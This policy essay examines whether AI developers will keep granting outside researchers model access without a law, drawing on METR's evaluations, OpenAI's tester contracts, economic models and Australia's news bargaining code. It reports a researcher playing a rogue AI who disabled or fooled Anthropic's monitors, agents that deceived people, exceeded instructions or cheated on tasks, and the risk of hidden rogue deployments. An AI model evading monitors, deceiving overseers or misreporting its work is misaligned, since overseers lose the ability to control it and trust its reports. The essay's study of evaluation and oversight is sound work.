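# Whether AI developers will keep giving outside researchers access through intermediaries without a law requiring it

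## What access intermediaries do and what developers give up by joining them

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers exchange text with their most capable AI models over the internet, but keep the models themselves on company servers. Researchers can learn something about whether such a model could help someone build a weapon, or whether it deceives its users, by using it as any customer would, but they need the developer's help to learn much more.

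An access intermediary is a body that stands between AI developers and outside researchers. It may vet the researchers, negotiate the terms, host the access or run the tests. Almost all such access rests on the developer's consent, which the developer can withdraw. Whether developers will keep consenting without a law requiring it depends a good deal on what they lose and gain by doing so.

### Why outsiders need the developer

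Researchers can test a public product without anyone's permission, but fully assuring that a system is trustworthy often takes collaboration with the company, according to *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) from NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department. One reason is that the released product has safety filters, which hide what the underlying model can do. Query limits can also keep testers from running enough trials, and they can start only after the model is on the market.

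Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) surveyed six developers in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*. They found that researchers using ordinary accounts could be banned under the terms of service for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws. Most of the six also gave too little information about model versions for others to repeat an experiment. Developers that ran access programmes chose the participants, and could favour work that matched their own priorities or threatened them less commercially. Harrington and Vermeulen wanted policymakers to create a programme with an independent mediator, an early form of the broker idea.

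When a developer uses an intermediary, someone outside the company chooses the researchers. The intermediary can also vet them, which NTIA thought necessary because outside access puts trade secrets and personal data at risk. It can also offer common terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, under which developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

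### One request, from application to publication

Suppose a university team wants to test whether a new model can guide a novice through a dangerous biology procedure. The team applies to the intermediary, which checks who they are, who funds them and whether they can keep information confidential. If the team passes, the intermediary and the developer agree on which model the team will see, for how long, and who may read the team's draft. The EU already has a similar vetting step for social media. Under its Digital Services Act (DSA), a national regulator approves a "vetted researcher", and the platform must then supply non-public data.

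Someone also has to host the test, but the research team would rather not show the developer its questions, and the developer will not hand over its model. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a pilot of one solution, a secure enclave, with staff from Anthropic and the UK government's AI institute. A secure enclave is a sealed area of computer hardware that lets two parties run a joint computation while keeping their inputs private from each other. The institute supplied a biology dataset, and Anthropic supplied an open-source model as a stand-in for its own. The pilot was small and did not show whether a developer would use the same setup for a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day.

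The best guide to the later stages is a 2026 exercise by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside developers could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before answering), and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and a public report on the whole exercise. Each company decided which of its non-public information could appear in the public report but had no right to approve the report itself. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as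 a courtesy. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

Any of the four companies could have withdrawn silently before approving its facts for release. METR says it relies on good relations with companies, and that this influenced both its decision to let them withdraw and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, though it stands by its conclusions.

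An intermediary that will need the company's cooperation again next year is therefore less independent than it looks. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, likewise argues that the conflict-of-interest rules in AEF-1, a 2025 standard for independent evaluations, cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing a current evaluation. A broker would take some of that pressure off individual researchers but would face it itself unless a law guaranteed its access. A designated broker has that guarantee because the law names it and requires developers to give it access.

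### Levels of access

"Access" can mean anything from a discounted customer account to a desk in the developer's office. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three aspects of access that people often conflate: what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they get. It then defines three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the one before.

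| Level | What testers can do with the model | What they learn about it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Query the released product, filters included | Whatever the developer publishes | After release only |
| AL1 (black-box) | Query it before release, with filters on or off; see chains of thought and versions without safety training | System prompt, outline of training topics, assertions about internal test results, list and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
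| AL2 (grey-box) | Train it further on their own data; see the probabilities behind its word choices | Detailed methods of internal evaluations, settings used in deployment | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 (white-box) | Inspect and alter its internal states; examine the safety filters directly | Breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts, rules on staff access | More than 20 business days |

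Deeper access matters because asking a model questions is an inefficient way to find rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who asks 1,000 times has roughly a one in ten chance of seeing it. A tester who can see the model's underlying probabilities can estimate the rate directly. One kind of access also does not make up for the lack of another. Charnock and colleagues note that some hidden flaws, such as backdoors, are very hard to find from outside even with the full training data, and that a stack of internal documents is of little use to someone who has only a few days to read it.

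Some research questions don't require deep access to a model. In NTIA's example, a researcher checking an application for unlawful discrimination may need only its inputs and outputs. For dangerous capabilities, Charnock and colleagues treat AL1 as the minimum under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which asks signatories for "appropriate" access. They think frontier developers can clearly provide AL2. AL3 was still hypothetical in January 2026, when they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

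All three levels concern a model and its documentation. Brundage and colleagues would extend access to governance records, the allocation of computing power and interviews with staff. They argue that risk also comes from how an organisation behaves. Some of this has begun. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access", which makes its members embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors who work within the developer.

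### Who plays the role in 2026

Five bodies come up constantly in discussions of outside access to AI models:

- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models itself, with no legal power to demand them; Anthropic and OpenAI have given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models itself, under voluntary agreements that go back to the memoranda its predecessor signed with the same two companies, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced.
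- METR runs its own evaluations and reviews developers' risk reports, as the running list in METR's *Updates* shows.
- Apollo Research is another evaluator, which has tested Anthropic's models before release.
- The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of evaluators that writes standards, AEF-1 among them; the research nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

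Four of these are evaluators, and the fifth sets standards for evaluators. None of them mainly brokers access for other researchers. OpenMined's enclave comes closer to doing so, but it was a pilot.

When a developer gives METR or AISI access, it admits a few specialists it knows, who have established security practices and expect to come back. A broker would ask it to admit people someone else had chosen, with questions the developer might not have picked. Good relations with evaluators are therefore weak evidence that a developer would work with a broker, while bad relations are stronger evidence that it would not, since evaluators are easier to admit. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, likewise describes embedded evaluation as a complement to broader access for independent researchers, not a replacement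 for it.

### What taking part costs, and what it buys

The most mundane thing developers give up is staff time. Employees have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the visiting researchers, and the few who know how are usually busy. METR thanked staff at all four companies in its pilot for substantial effort on a process with "no established template". An intermediary can reduce this work by setting terms once for everyone.

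Security is the strongest objection developers can raise. Charnock and colleagues note that the probabilities available at AL2 can reveal details of a model's architecture, and that a tester's notes on how to defeat a safety filter would be valuable to an attacker. Evaluators who work with several developers might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), its staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, only the people evaluating it can see its output, and new employees go through mock questioning to practise not leaking. Even so, METR (2026) disclosed two near-misses. In March attackers stole a key to publicly available models and ran up charges, and in May others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by accident. METR believes they got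 nothing sensitive. A developer could reasonably worry about a broker that serves dozens of university teams and has a smaller security budget. Remote interfaces and on-site testing reduce much of that risk by keeping the model on the developer's own machines, but they don't address what testers learn.

Developers also risk an evaluator discovering something embarrassing, possibly in the weeks before a launch. Twenty business days is about a month, and developers release new models every few months. A model may change so much in that month that the test results no longer apply to the product.

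In return, developers get free or cheap expertise. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's work with NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, turned up two new vulnerabilities. Together they could have let an attacker take remote control of the computer an OpenAI agent was using and impersonate the agent's user on other websites. OpenAI's engineers had at first thought the flaws couldn't be exploited. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and found several more weaknesses.

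Developers also get credibility. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, says outside assessment can add confidence in safety claims. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant, so it shows the evidence to evaluators and has them report their conclusions.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often submit to outside assessments that no law requires. Their argument is reasonable, but it applies only to access that companies chose to give, on terms they accepted. A company can fix a vulnerability without the public hearing of it, so it keeps most of the technical benefit of outside testing even if it restricts what testers publish. Credibility, however, requires publication, and probably some unfavorable findings now and then. A developer under pressure would therefore probably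 keep the testers but impose stricter terms on them.

### How access erodes, and three ways to respond

Researchers can lose access they once had in several ways. A developer can end it entirely, as Meta did when it shut down CrowdTangle, a tool researchers had used to track social media posts. A developer can also narrow it by offering fewer models, shallower access or access for fewer people. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, although AISI had tested an OpenAI model only days before. Or a developer can keep access formally in place but provide it too late or too briefly to be useful. Apollo Research and AISI had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, compared with the 20 business days in the EU code.

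The fourth form is tighter control over publication, which is the hardest to measure because it can come with better access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it contained information that could speed up rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers had to take more on trust.

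Governments have three broad options.

1. Voluntary participation leaves access to agreements and pledges that a developer can narrow or end without legal penalty. Its supporters rely on the benefits to developers, and on shared standards and outside pressure, to keep companies in.

2. A conditional mandate is a legal duty that lies dormant while a developer takes part in an approved voluntary arrangement. It applies only to a developer that fails to take part.

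3. A statutory access duty obliges developers to supply access, here to a designated broker, whether or not they have cooperated before. Article 40 of the DSA already puts very large online platforms under a duty of this type, with national regulators vetting the researchers.

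## The case for leaving participation voluntary

In August 2026 David Sacks, a podcast host who had been President Trump's AI czar, warned against creating "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Sacks wrote that any AI regulator would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and would handicap the US against China, which would not accept the same limits. He was arguing with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whom he accuses of using fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. Amodei had written that the effect of regulation depends on its content, and that many of the rules Anthropic favours exempt smaller companies or less capable models. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reported the exchange and mostly sided with Amodei, noting that San Francisco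 has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules and that China already regulates some aspects of AI, such as labelling AI-generated content, more strictly than the US does.

Sacks objects to requiring an agency's approval before a company can release a model. A law requiring developers to give researchers access need not include that requirement. Article 40 of the DSA makes platforms hand over data, but they don't have to wait for the research to finish before changing their products. The queue argument does apply to a law that requires a minimum period of testing before release. CAISI has fewer than 200 staff, according to The Next Web, and a broker of that size could easily become a bottleneck if it had to examine every frontier model for a month before launch.

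### Testing changes faster than law

Supporters of voluntary participation have a better argument, which is that evaluation methods change quickly. OpenAI describes the change in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Evaluators used to type a question into a model and grade the answer. Models now work through long tasks with tools, and the result depends heavily on how much computation the tester uses and on the "harness", the software that manages the model's tools and memory. When AISI raised the budget in one hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. Testers also have to read what the model did. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded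 runs in which the model had cheated.

A law written in 2024 around a right to query models might well have given testers neither the transcripts nor the budget for work like this. Cotra (2026) makes a related point in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which she wrote for herself rather than for METR, where she works. She says there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of humans losing control of AI, and worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Her argument only partly supports voluntary participation, since her remedy is for companies to disclose much more of their evidence. Legislators can also write a broad duty and leave a regulator to update the details.

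Private terms can change quickly, though. In October 2026 METR staff published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026), which covers part of Anthropic's August report on the dangers its models pose. According to the review, Anthropic had the right to veto it or redact any of it, and did neither. Sixteen days later METR published its assessment of AI-accelerated research at Anthropic under different terms. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. No legislature works that fast, but the next contract could restore the veto just as quickly.

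Developers also want outside findings for their own use. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify, it tried to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them through further training. Few outside groups had the resources to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked them to criticise its methods instead. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes several weeks of exchanges that changed the final training procedure. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. It probably would not have done all this if it had only wanted outside approval.

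### The US testing agreements

In the United States, voluntary testing agreements expanded from two companies to five in 21 months without an act of Congress. MeriTalk notes that CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

Each company agrees to let CAISI evaluate its models before and after their public release and do related research. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weakened or missing safeguards. Evaluators from across government can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. NIST says the agreements have "the flexibility required to rapidly respond to continued AI advancements".

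A company that leaves its agreement faces no legal penalty. The Next Web describes the agreements as commitments, not contracts, which a company can drop at any time. CAISI cannot demand a model, delay its release or block it. A company that discovered a dangerous ability in its model could decline to submit the model and release it anyway. Doing so would damage the company's reputation and perhaps prompt legislation.

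The government can leave just as easily. No law establishes CAISI, although some members of Congress have drafted bills to do so, as Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports. The Trump administration has already renamed the office, shifted its focus to standards and national security, and renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to match its own priorities. This flexibility makes it hard for outsiders to know what obligations the companies will have to CAISI in two years.

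The second American arrangement is narrower. An executive order of June 2, 2026 told officials to design tests of whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks, and they finished by their August deadline. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, the tests are meant to take place before models reach wide use, and participation is voluntary. In May, The Next Web had reported that the options under discussion for a review process went as far as mandatory approval before deployment. The White House chose voluntary tests even though AI agents had broken into real companies only weeks before the framework was complete.

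The framework came just two months after the order, and supporters can fairly say that a statute would have taken longer. But neither arrangement gives university teams a way to run their own studies. NIST's announcement covers government evaluators, and the August framework covers one kind of danger.

### What METR learned by being let in

METR's frontier risk report of May 2026 is the better evidence that cooperation can go deeper than a statute would. The four participating companies opened their internal models to METR and, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), also told it about incidents in which agents had misbehaved and about aspects of how the models were built. METR could establish from the architecture that none of the companies' best models can do long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down, which makes it more likely that a company can catch a misbehaving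 agent by reading its reasoning.

METR also had one of its researchers spend three weeks inside Anthropic playing a rogue AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have revealed the plan almost immediately if the monitors had been reading them. METR concluded that current models, which have to do their hard thinking in writing, would find it very difficult to do the same.

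METR found that on hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It judged that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from a company actively looking for one, but expected sturdier deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. METR says its broad access let it put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

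A law could compel much of this, including interviews, but it would have more trouble getting employees to volunteer an incident that no inspector knew to ask about. Because the exercise examined companies at a point in time, it also covered models they were using only internally, which a legal duty that applied at each product launch would have missed.

METR's November assessment looked more closely at a single company, Anthropic. METR committed the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff to the work between mid-August and late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment, although Anthropic let them use its models for free. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and forecasts for a future model. They did not have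 unrestricted access to internal systems or to the unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

METR studied whether AI was speeding up AI development. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

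Some of this was awkward for Anthropic. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the company was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

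The public would have learned none of this from testing the released product. Anthropic's redactions still kept much of the supporting evidence from readers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but would accept them if the alternative was no report. He also wanted Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the redacted material. His position is sensible, but it is awkward for anyone who thinks voluntary access is enough, because it relies on legal compulsion to obtain the most important evidence.

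### What OpenAI's testers sign

METR negotiated unusually good terms. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers, and they give a better idea of what a less established group might face.

Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may use their results for non-commercial research and academic publication, but they must first submit the work to OpenAI and get written approval. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. "Confidential information" covers the tester's own work product, the outputs of any unreleased OpenAI model, and the terms of the agreement. Under one excerpt, most confidentiality obligations end after two years, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain secret. The excerpt also exempts results from the publicly available version of a model from confidentiality.

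That last exception is narrower than it looks, because the public may never get the versions of a model that OpenAI gives pre-release testers. These include early versions and sometimes a "helpful-only" version that answers any request, however harmful. Testers are therefore least free to publish the most revealing results. Nothing in the excerpts gives them the right to tell readers that OpenAI refused approval, a right METR did have with Anthropic.

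OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, in money or free use of its models, and says payment never depends on the results. Some testers decline the offer. The company has approved critical-minded work before, including reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular, so its power to approve reports does not amount to censorship. But outsiders cannot count the reports that OpenAI turned down or that testers softened in advance.

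### Why a developer might not cheat

Supporters of voluntary access can argue from the theory of repeated games that a developer has reason to allow a bad report to come out even if it could suppress it. A developer releases models several times a year and will want a credible outsider to vouch for each one. If it blocks an unwelcome finding or misleads the evaluator, the evaluator can refuse to work with it again, and readers will trust its next safety claim less.

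Suppose an evaluator's testimony is worth *v* to the developer at each release, and the developer values each release at a fraction *d* of the one before it. If the developer hides a finding and loses the evaluator for good, it gives up *dv* + *d*²*v* + *d*³*v* + …, or *dv*/(1 − *d*). With *d* at 0.9, the loss is 9*v*, so the developer would hide the finding only if doing so were worth more than nine times the value of the testimony at one release.

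METR's dealings with Anthropic are one example. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, which had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's original review found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic could then have dropped METR, but it gave METR the August report to review and then let its staff in for eleven weeks. METR's running list of its work shows seven evaluations and reviews for Anthropic between October 2025 and early November 2026, and three for OpenAI over roughly the same period. METR has also raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can afford to lose a client, though it would still lose the access.

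The developer loses less by cheating if it can replace the evaluator. If a replacement's testimony is worth 80% as much as the first evaluator's, the developer loses only a fifth of the value at each release, and the total loss falls from 9*v* to 1.8*v*. If there is also only an even chance that anyone finds out, the expected loss halves to 0.9*v*. The developer would then cheat whenever hiding a finding was worth more than 0.9*v*, which is slightly less than the value of one good report.

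Developers have alternatives to any single evaluator. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and with the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. OpenAI says it wants a diverse group of assessors. Using several evaluators makes sense because no single one knows both virology and computer security, and pledges such as the White House Accord, which Anthropic has signed, will increase the demand for evaluators. But having more evaluators also makes it easier for a developer to switch after a bad review. This matters more when readers can't tell a rigorous evaluator from a lenient one, and most can't because the field has no settled methods.

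Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, even though the two had worked together for years and a government tester should be harder to replace. One skipped test does not refute the argument, but it shows that a long relationship does not guarantee continued access.

The value of *d* may be falling too. Repeated dealing restrains a company that expects the future to resemble the present. If METR is right that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, a developer could come to believe that the next year or two will decide who leads the industry. It would then care much more about avoiding a launch delay now than about its reputation with evaluators in 2030. The argument is therefore most reliable for routine findings about ordinary releases and least reliable for an alarming discovery about a model the company badly wants to ship.

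An intermediary could strengthen the incentive by choosing the evaluators itself, so that a developer could not replace a strict one with a lenient one. A voluntary participant could still leave the intermediary, but it would have to do so openly and lose every evaluator at once, which would hurt it more than quietly letting one contract lapse.

### The Paris Call

The newest international pledge commits its signatories to less than any of this. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. But Google and Meta had given METR access to their internal models earlier in the year, so not signing is a poor guide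 to whether a company will cooperate.

Signatories promise to arrange outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadline for either promise and no common limit on risk. A company that had arranged no outside tests by 2030 could still say it was keeping its promise.

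## The case for a mandate that applies only to developers who do not take part

A conditional mandate would attach a legal consequence to pledges like the Paris Call. Developers who did not take part would face a duty more burdensome than cooperating, so supporters hope that it would rarely apply.

### When a company prefers to take part

The reasoning comes from environmental economics. In the 1990s, governments were signing voluntary agreements with polluting industries. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Segerson and Miceli (1998) modelled a polluter that accepts such an agreement because a legislature might otherwise pass a law. Both sides can gain, because a flexible agreement can cost a company less to follow than a law and cost a government less to run, as the same economists noted in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997).

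The polluter compares the cost of the agreement with the expected cost of the law. Adapted to research access, with an extra term for what a company gains by cooperating, the condition for taking part is

*v* − *r* ≤ *p* × *m*

Here *v* is the cost of taking part, and *r* is the private benefit, such as free expertise and credibility. The variable *p* is the company's estimate of the chance that a law will follow if it refuses, and *m* is what that law would cost the company.

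Suppose, for illustration, that *v* is 5, *r* is 1 and *m* is 10, all in millions of dollars a year. Taking part has a net cost of 4, so the company stays as long as 10*p* is at least 4, or *p* is at least 0.4. If an election brings in a government that dislikes regulation and *p* falls to 0.2, refusing has an expected cost of only 2, so the company leaves.

Or suppose the politics stay the same, but shortly before launch a research team discovers that the company's new model gives good advice on making a nerve agent. Delay and bad publicity raise *v* to 9. The net cost is now 8, and the company stays only if it thinks a law is at least 80% likely. If the public heard about the finding, legislators might become more willing to act, which would raise *p* too. But a finding that the company can keep private raises *v* without changing *p*.

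The company may not need to leave. With *p* at 0.2, it would still accept an arrangement that cost it up to 3, so it can offer to stay if the intermediary drops some of its demands. An intermediary with no better option will probably agree. Segerson and Miceli found that voluntary agreements could make environmental protection better or worse, depending partly on how strong the threat was and who had the bargaining power. For AI, a weak threat would probably lead first to fewer models and shorter tests, and only later to companies openly leaving.

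A general threat of regulation also has a free-rider problem. If four of five developers cooperate, legislators see little reason to act, and the fifth can refuse at almost no risk. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry facing an emissions tax if it missed a collective target. They found that some firms had reason to join despite the free-riding. That may be enough for pollution, where one firm's cuts can offset another's emissions, but it helps much less with AI safety, because testing Google's model tells you little about what xAI's can do.

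Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, was more sceptical. He argued that agreements offering companies modest technical help and good publicity may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out a tax. In that case *p* is close to zero, and companies take part only if *r* covers the whole cost. CAISI's testing agreements look much like this.

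### What changes when the threat is already law

Under a conditional mandate, the trigger is already law, so the company has to guess whether the government will enforce it rather than whether a legislature will act. The probability of enforcement, *q*, therefore replaces *p*.

There are two reasons to expect *q* to be higher. A statute survives a change of government unless someone repeals it. A well-written trigger also depends on each company's own conduct, so the fifth company can't avoid the duty just because its four rivals cooperate. But *q* may still be low, and even a high *q* won't keep the company in if the duty is mild, as the last two rows of this table show.

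| Situation | Net cost of taking part | Expected cost of refusing | The company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible law, *p* = 0.4 | 4 | 4 | Just stays |
| Possible law, *p* = 0.2 | 4 | 2 | Leaves |
| Possible law, *p* = 0.4, after a bad finding | 8 | 4 | Leaves |
| Written trigger, *q* = 0.9, after a bad finding | 8 | 9 | Stays |
| Written trigger that ministers dislike using, *q* = 0.3 | 4 | 3 | Leaves |
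| Written trigger, *q* = 0.9, but a mild duty, *m* = 4 | 4 | 3.6 | Leaves |

The last row implies that the dormant duty has to be more burdensome for a company than the voluntary arrangement. Otherwise, the company may as well refuse to cooperate and hope that nobody enforces the duty. The less reliable the enforcement, the more burdensome the duty has to be.

Legislators can't fix weak enforcement just by making the penalty enormous. A penalty of 100 with a 3% chance of enforcement has an expected cost of 3, which is less than the 4 the company saves by leaving. Officials may also be less willing to impose a very harsh penalty.

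### Australia's news code

Australia has tried a conditional mandate on technology companies, although its aim was to make them pay news publishers, not give researchers access. It began with a looser threat in December 2019, when the government asked the platforms and publishers to agree on a voluntary code and said it might otherwise develop a mandatory one. The competition regulator, the ACCC, soon reported limited progress and thought a voluntary agreement on payment was unlikely, according to the explanatory memorandum to the Australian Government's *Treasury Laws Amendment (News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code) Bill* (2021). In April 2020 the government told the ACCC to draft a mandatory code.

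The resulting law is the Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code) Act* (2021). Under section 52E, a minister "may" designate a platform. The minister must first consider whether the platform has far more bargaining power than news businesses, and whether its agreements with them have made a "significant contribution to the sustainability of the Australian news industry". The minister must also give the platform at least 30 days' written notice. A designated platform must negotiate with registered publishers. If negotiation and mediation fail, arbitrators choose between the two sides' final offers.

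The government added the credit for existing deals late in the process, days after Meta removed news from Facebook in Australia. *Amendments to media bargaining code* (2021), a statement by Paul Fletcher, then communications minister, announced the change along with the notice requirement. After that, platforms knew they could probably avoid designation by signing enough deals, but nobody told them how many were enough.

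At first this worked well. The Australian Treasury's *News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code* (2022), a review of the first year, counted more than 30 agreements, including 23 with Google and, by Meta's own count, 13 with Meta. It judged that the companies were highly unlikely to have signed them without the code. The public broadcaster ABC used its share of the money to create 57 regional jobs. No minister had designated any platform, and the ACCC believed the threat of designation was having the intended effect.

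But Meta appeared to stop negotiating in the second half of 2021, within a year of the law taking effect. It turned down SBS, another public broadcaster, and The Conversation, a site that publishes articles by academics, and both complained that it gave no reason. Meta told the review that its budget was limited. The commercial radio industry said that 95% of its networks could not get a deal with Meta and 90% could not get one with Google. Treasury could not check how much the publishers with deals had received, because neither they nor the platforms would hand over the contracts.

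Meta's deals ran for three years. On March 1, 2024, the company announced that it would sign no new ones for traditional news content in Australia and several other countries, Pal and Jackson (2024) reported for Reuters. In the Australian Government's *Meta's news content announcement* (2024), ministers called this a "dereliction" and promised to work through all the options under the code.

They did not designate Meta. The difficulty, as the Australian Treasury's *News Bargaining Incentive* (2025) explains, is that the code can apply only to a platform that carries news. If Meta had responded to designation by removing news, there would have been nothing to arbitrate, and small publishers that rely on Facebook for readers would have suffered. Meta could therefore reduce *m* to almost nothing by giving up a part of its service that it did not much need, as it had already shown in 2021 that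 it was willing to do.

### The 2026 repair

In December 2024 the government announced a replacement threat, the News Bargaining Incentive. Parliament passed it in August 2026, and it came into force on August 27, according to the Australian Taxation Office's web page *News bargaining incentive*. The law covers groups with a large social media or search service and more than A$250 million a year in Australian digital advertising revenue. They owe 2.75% of that revenue whether or not they carry news, but can reduce the charge by paying publishers.

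The law firm JWS sets out the rules in *Changes to Australia's news media bargaining laws* (2026). A platform must have eligible spending with at least eight separate news groups. Each dollar it pays to a large publisher takes $1.50 off the charge, and each dollar to a small or medium one takes off $2. A platform with A$1 billion in advertising revenue would owe A$27.5 million, but could cancel the charge by spending about A$18.3 million on deals with large publishers, or less if some of the money went to small or medium ones. The legislature has deliberately made refusing to make deals more expensive than making them. Fahey (2026), in *Australia passes law to levy tech giants that fail to pay*, adds that no single agreement can offset more than 25% of a platform's potential liability.

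This trigger is much better than the one in the 2021 code. Nobody has to declare that Meta has failed. Meta owes the money unless it can show that it has made the deals, and it can't avoid paying by removing news from Facebook.

But the repair came almost 30 months after Meta's announcement. Press estimates, which Treasury could not verify, put Meta's deals at around A$70 million a year, so the delay was worth a lot to the company. The government recovered part of this by applying the charge from the 2025–26 financial year, which had already ended when the law commenced. An AI developer that stopped giving access in March 2024 would have released several generations of models by August 2026, and a later charge could not give researchers the chance to test those models before release.

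A second problem with an AI version is that money can't replace access to the model. Treasury wanted platforms to sign deals and hoped to collect no revenue. If a platform pays instead, the government passes the money to publishers, who get much of what they wanted. An AI developer that paid a fee to keep its model closed would fund some research but reveal nothing about the model. A charge could help make refusal expensive, but it has to be backed by a duty to supply access.

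### Immunity in the United States, common rules in Europe

The December 2021 draft of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, by Senators Chris Coons, Rob Portman and Amy Klobuchar, would have required social media companies to supply data for research projects approved by the National Science Foundation. A company that refused would have faced action by the Federal Trade Commission and could have lost its immunity under Section 230, the US law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The 2021 draft never became law.

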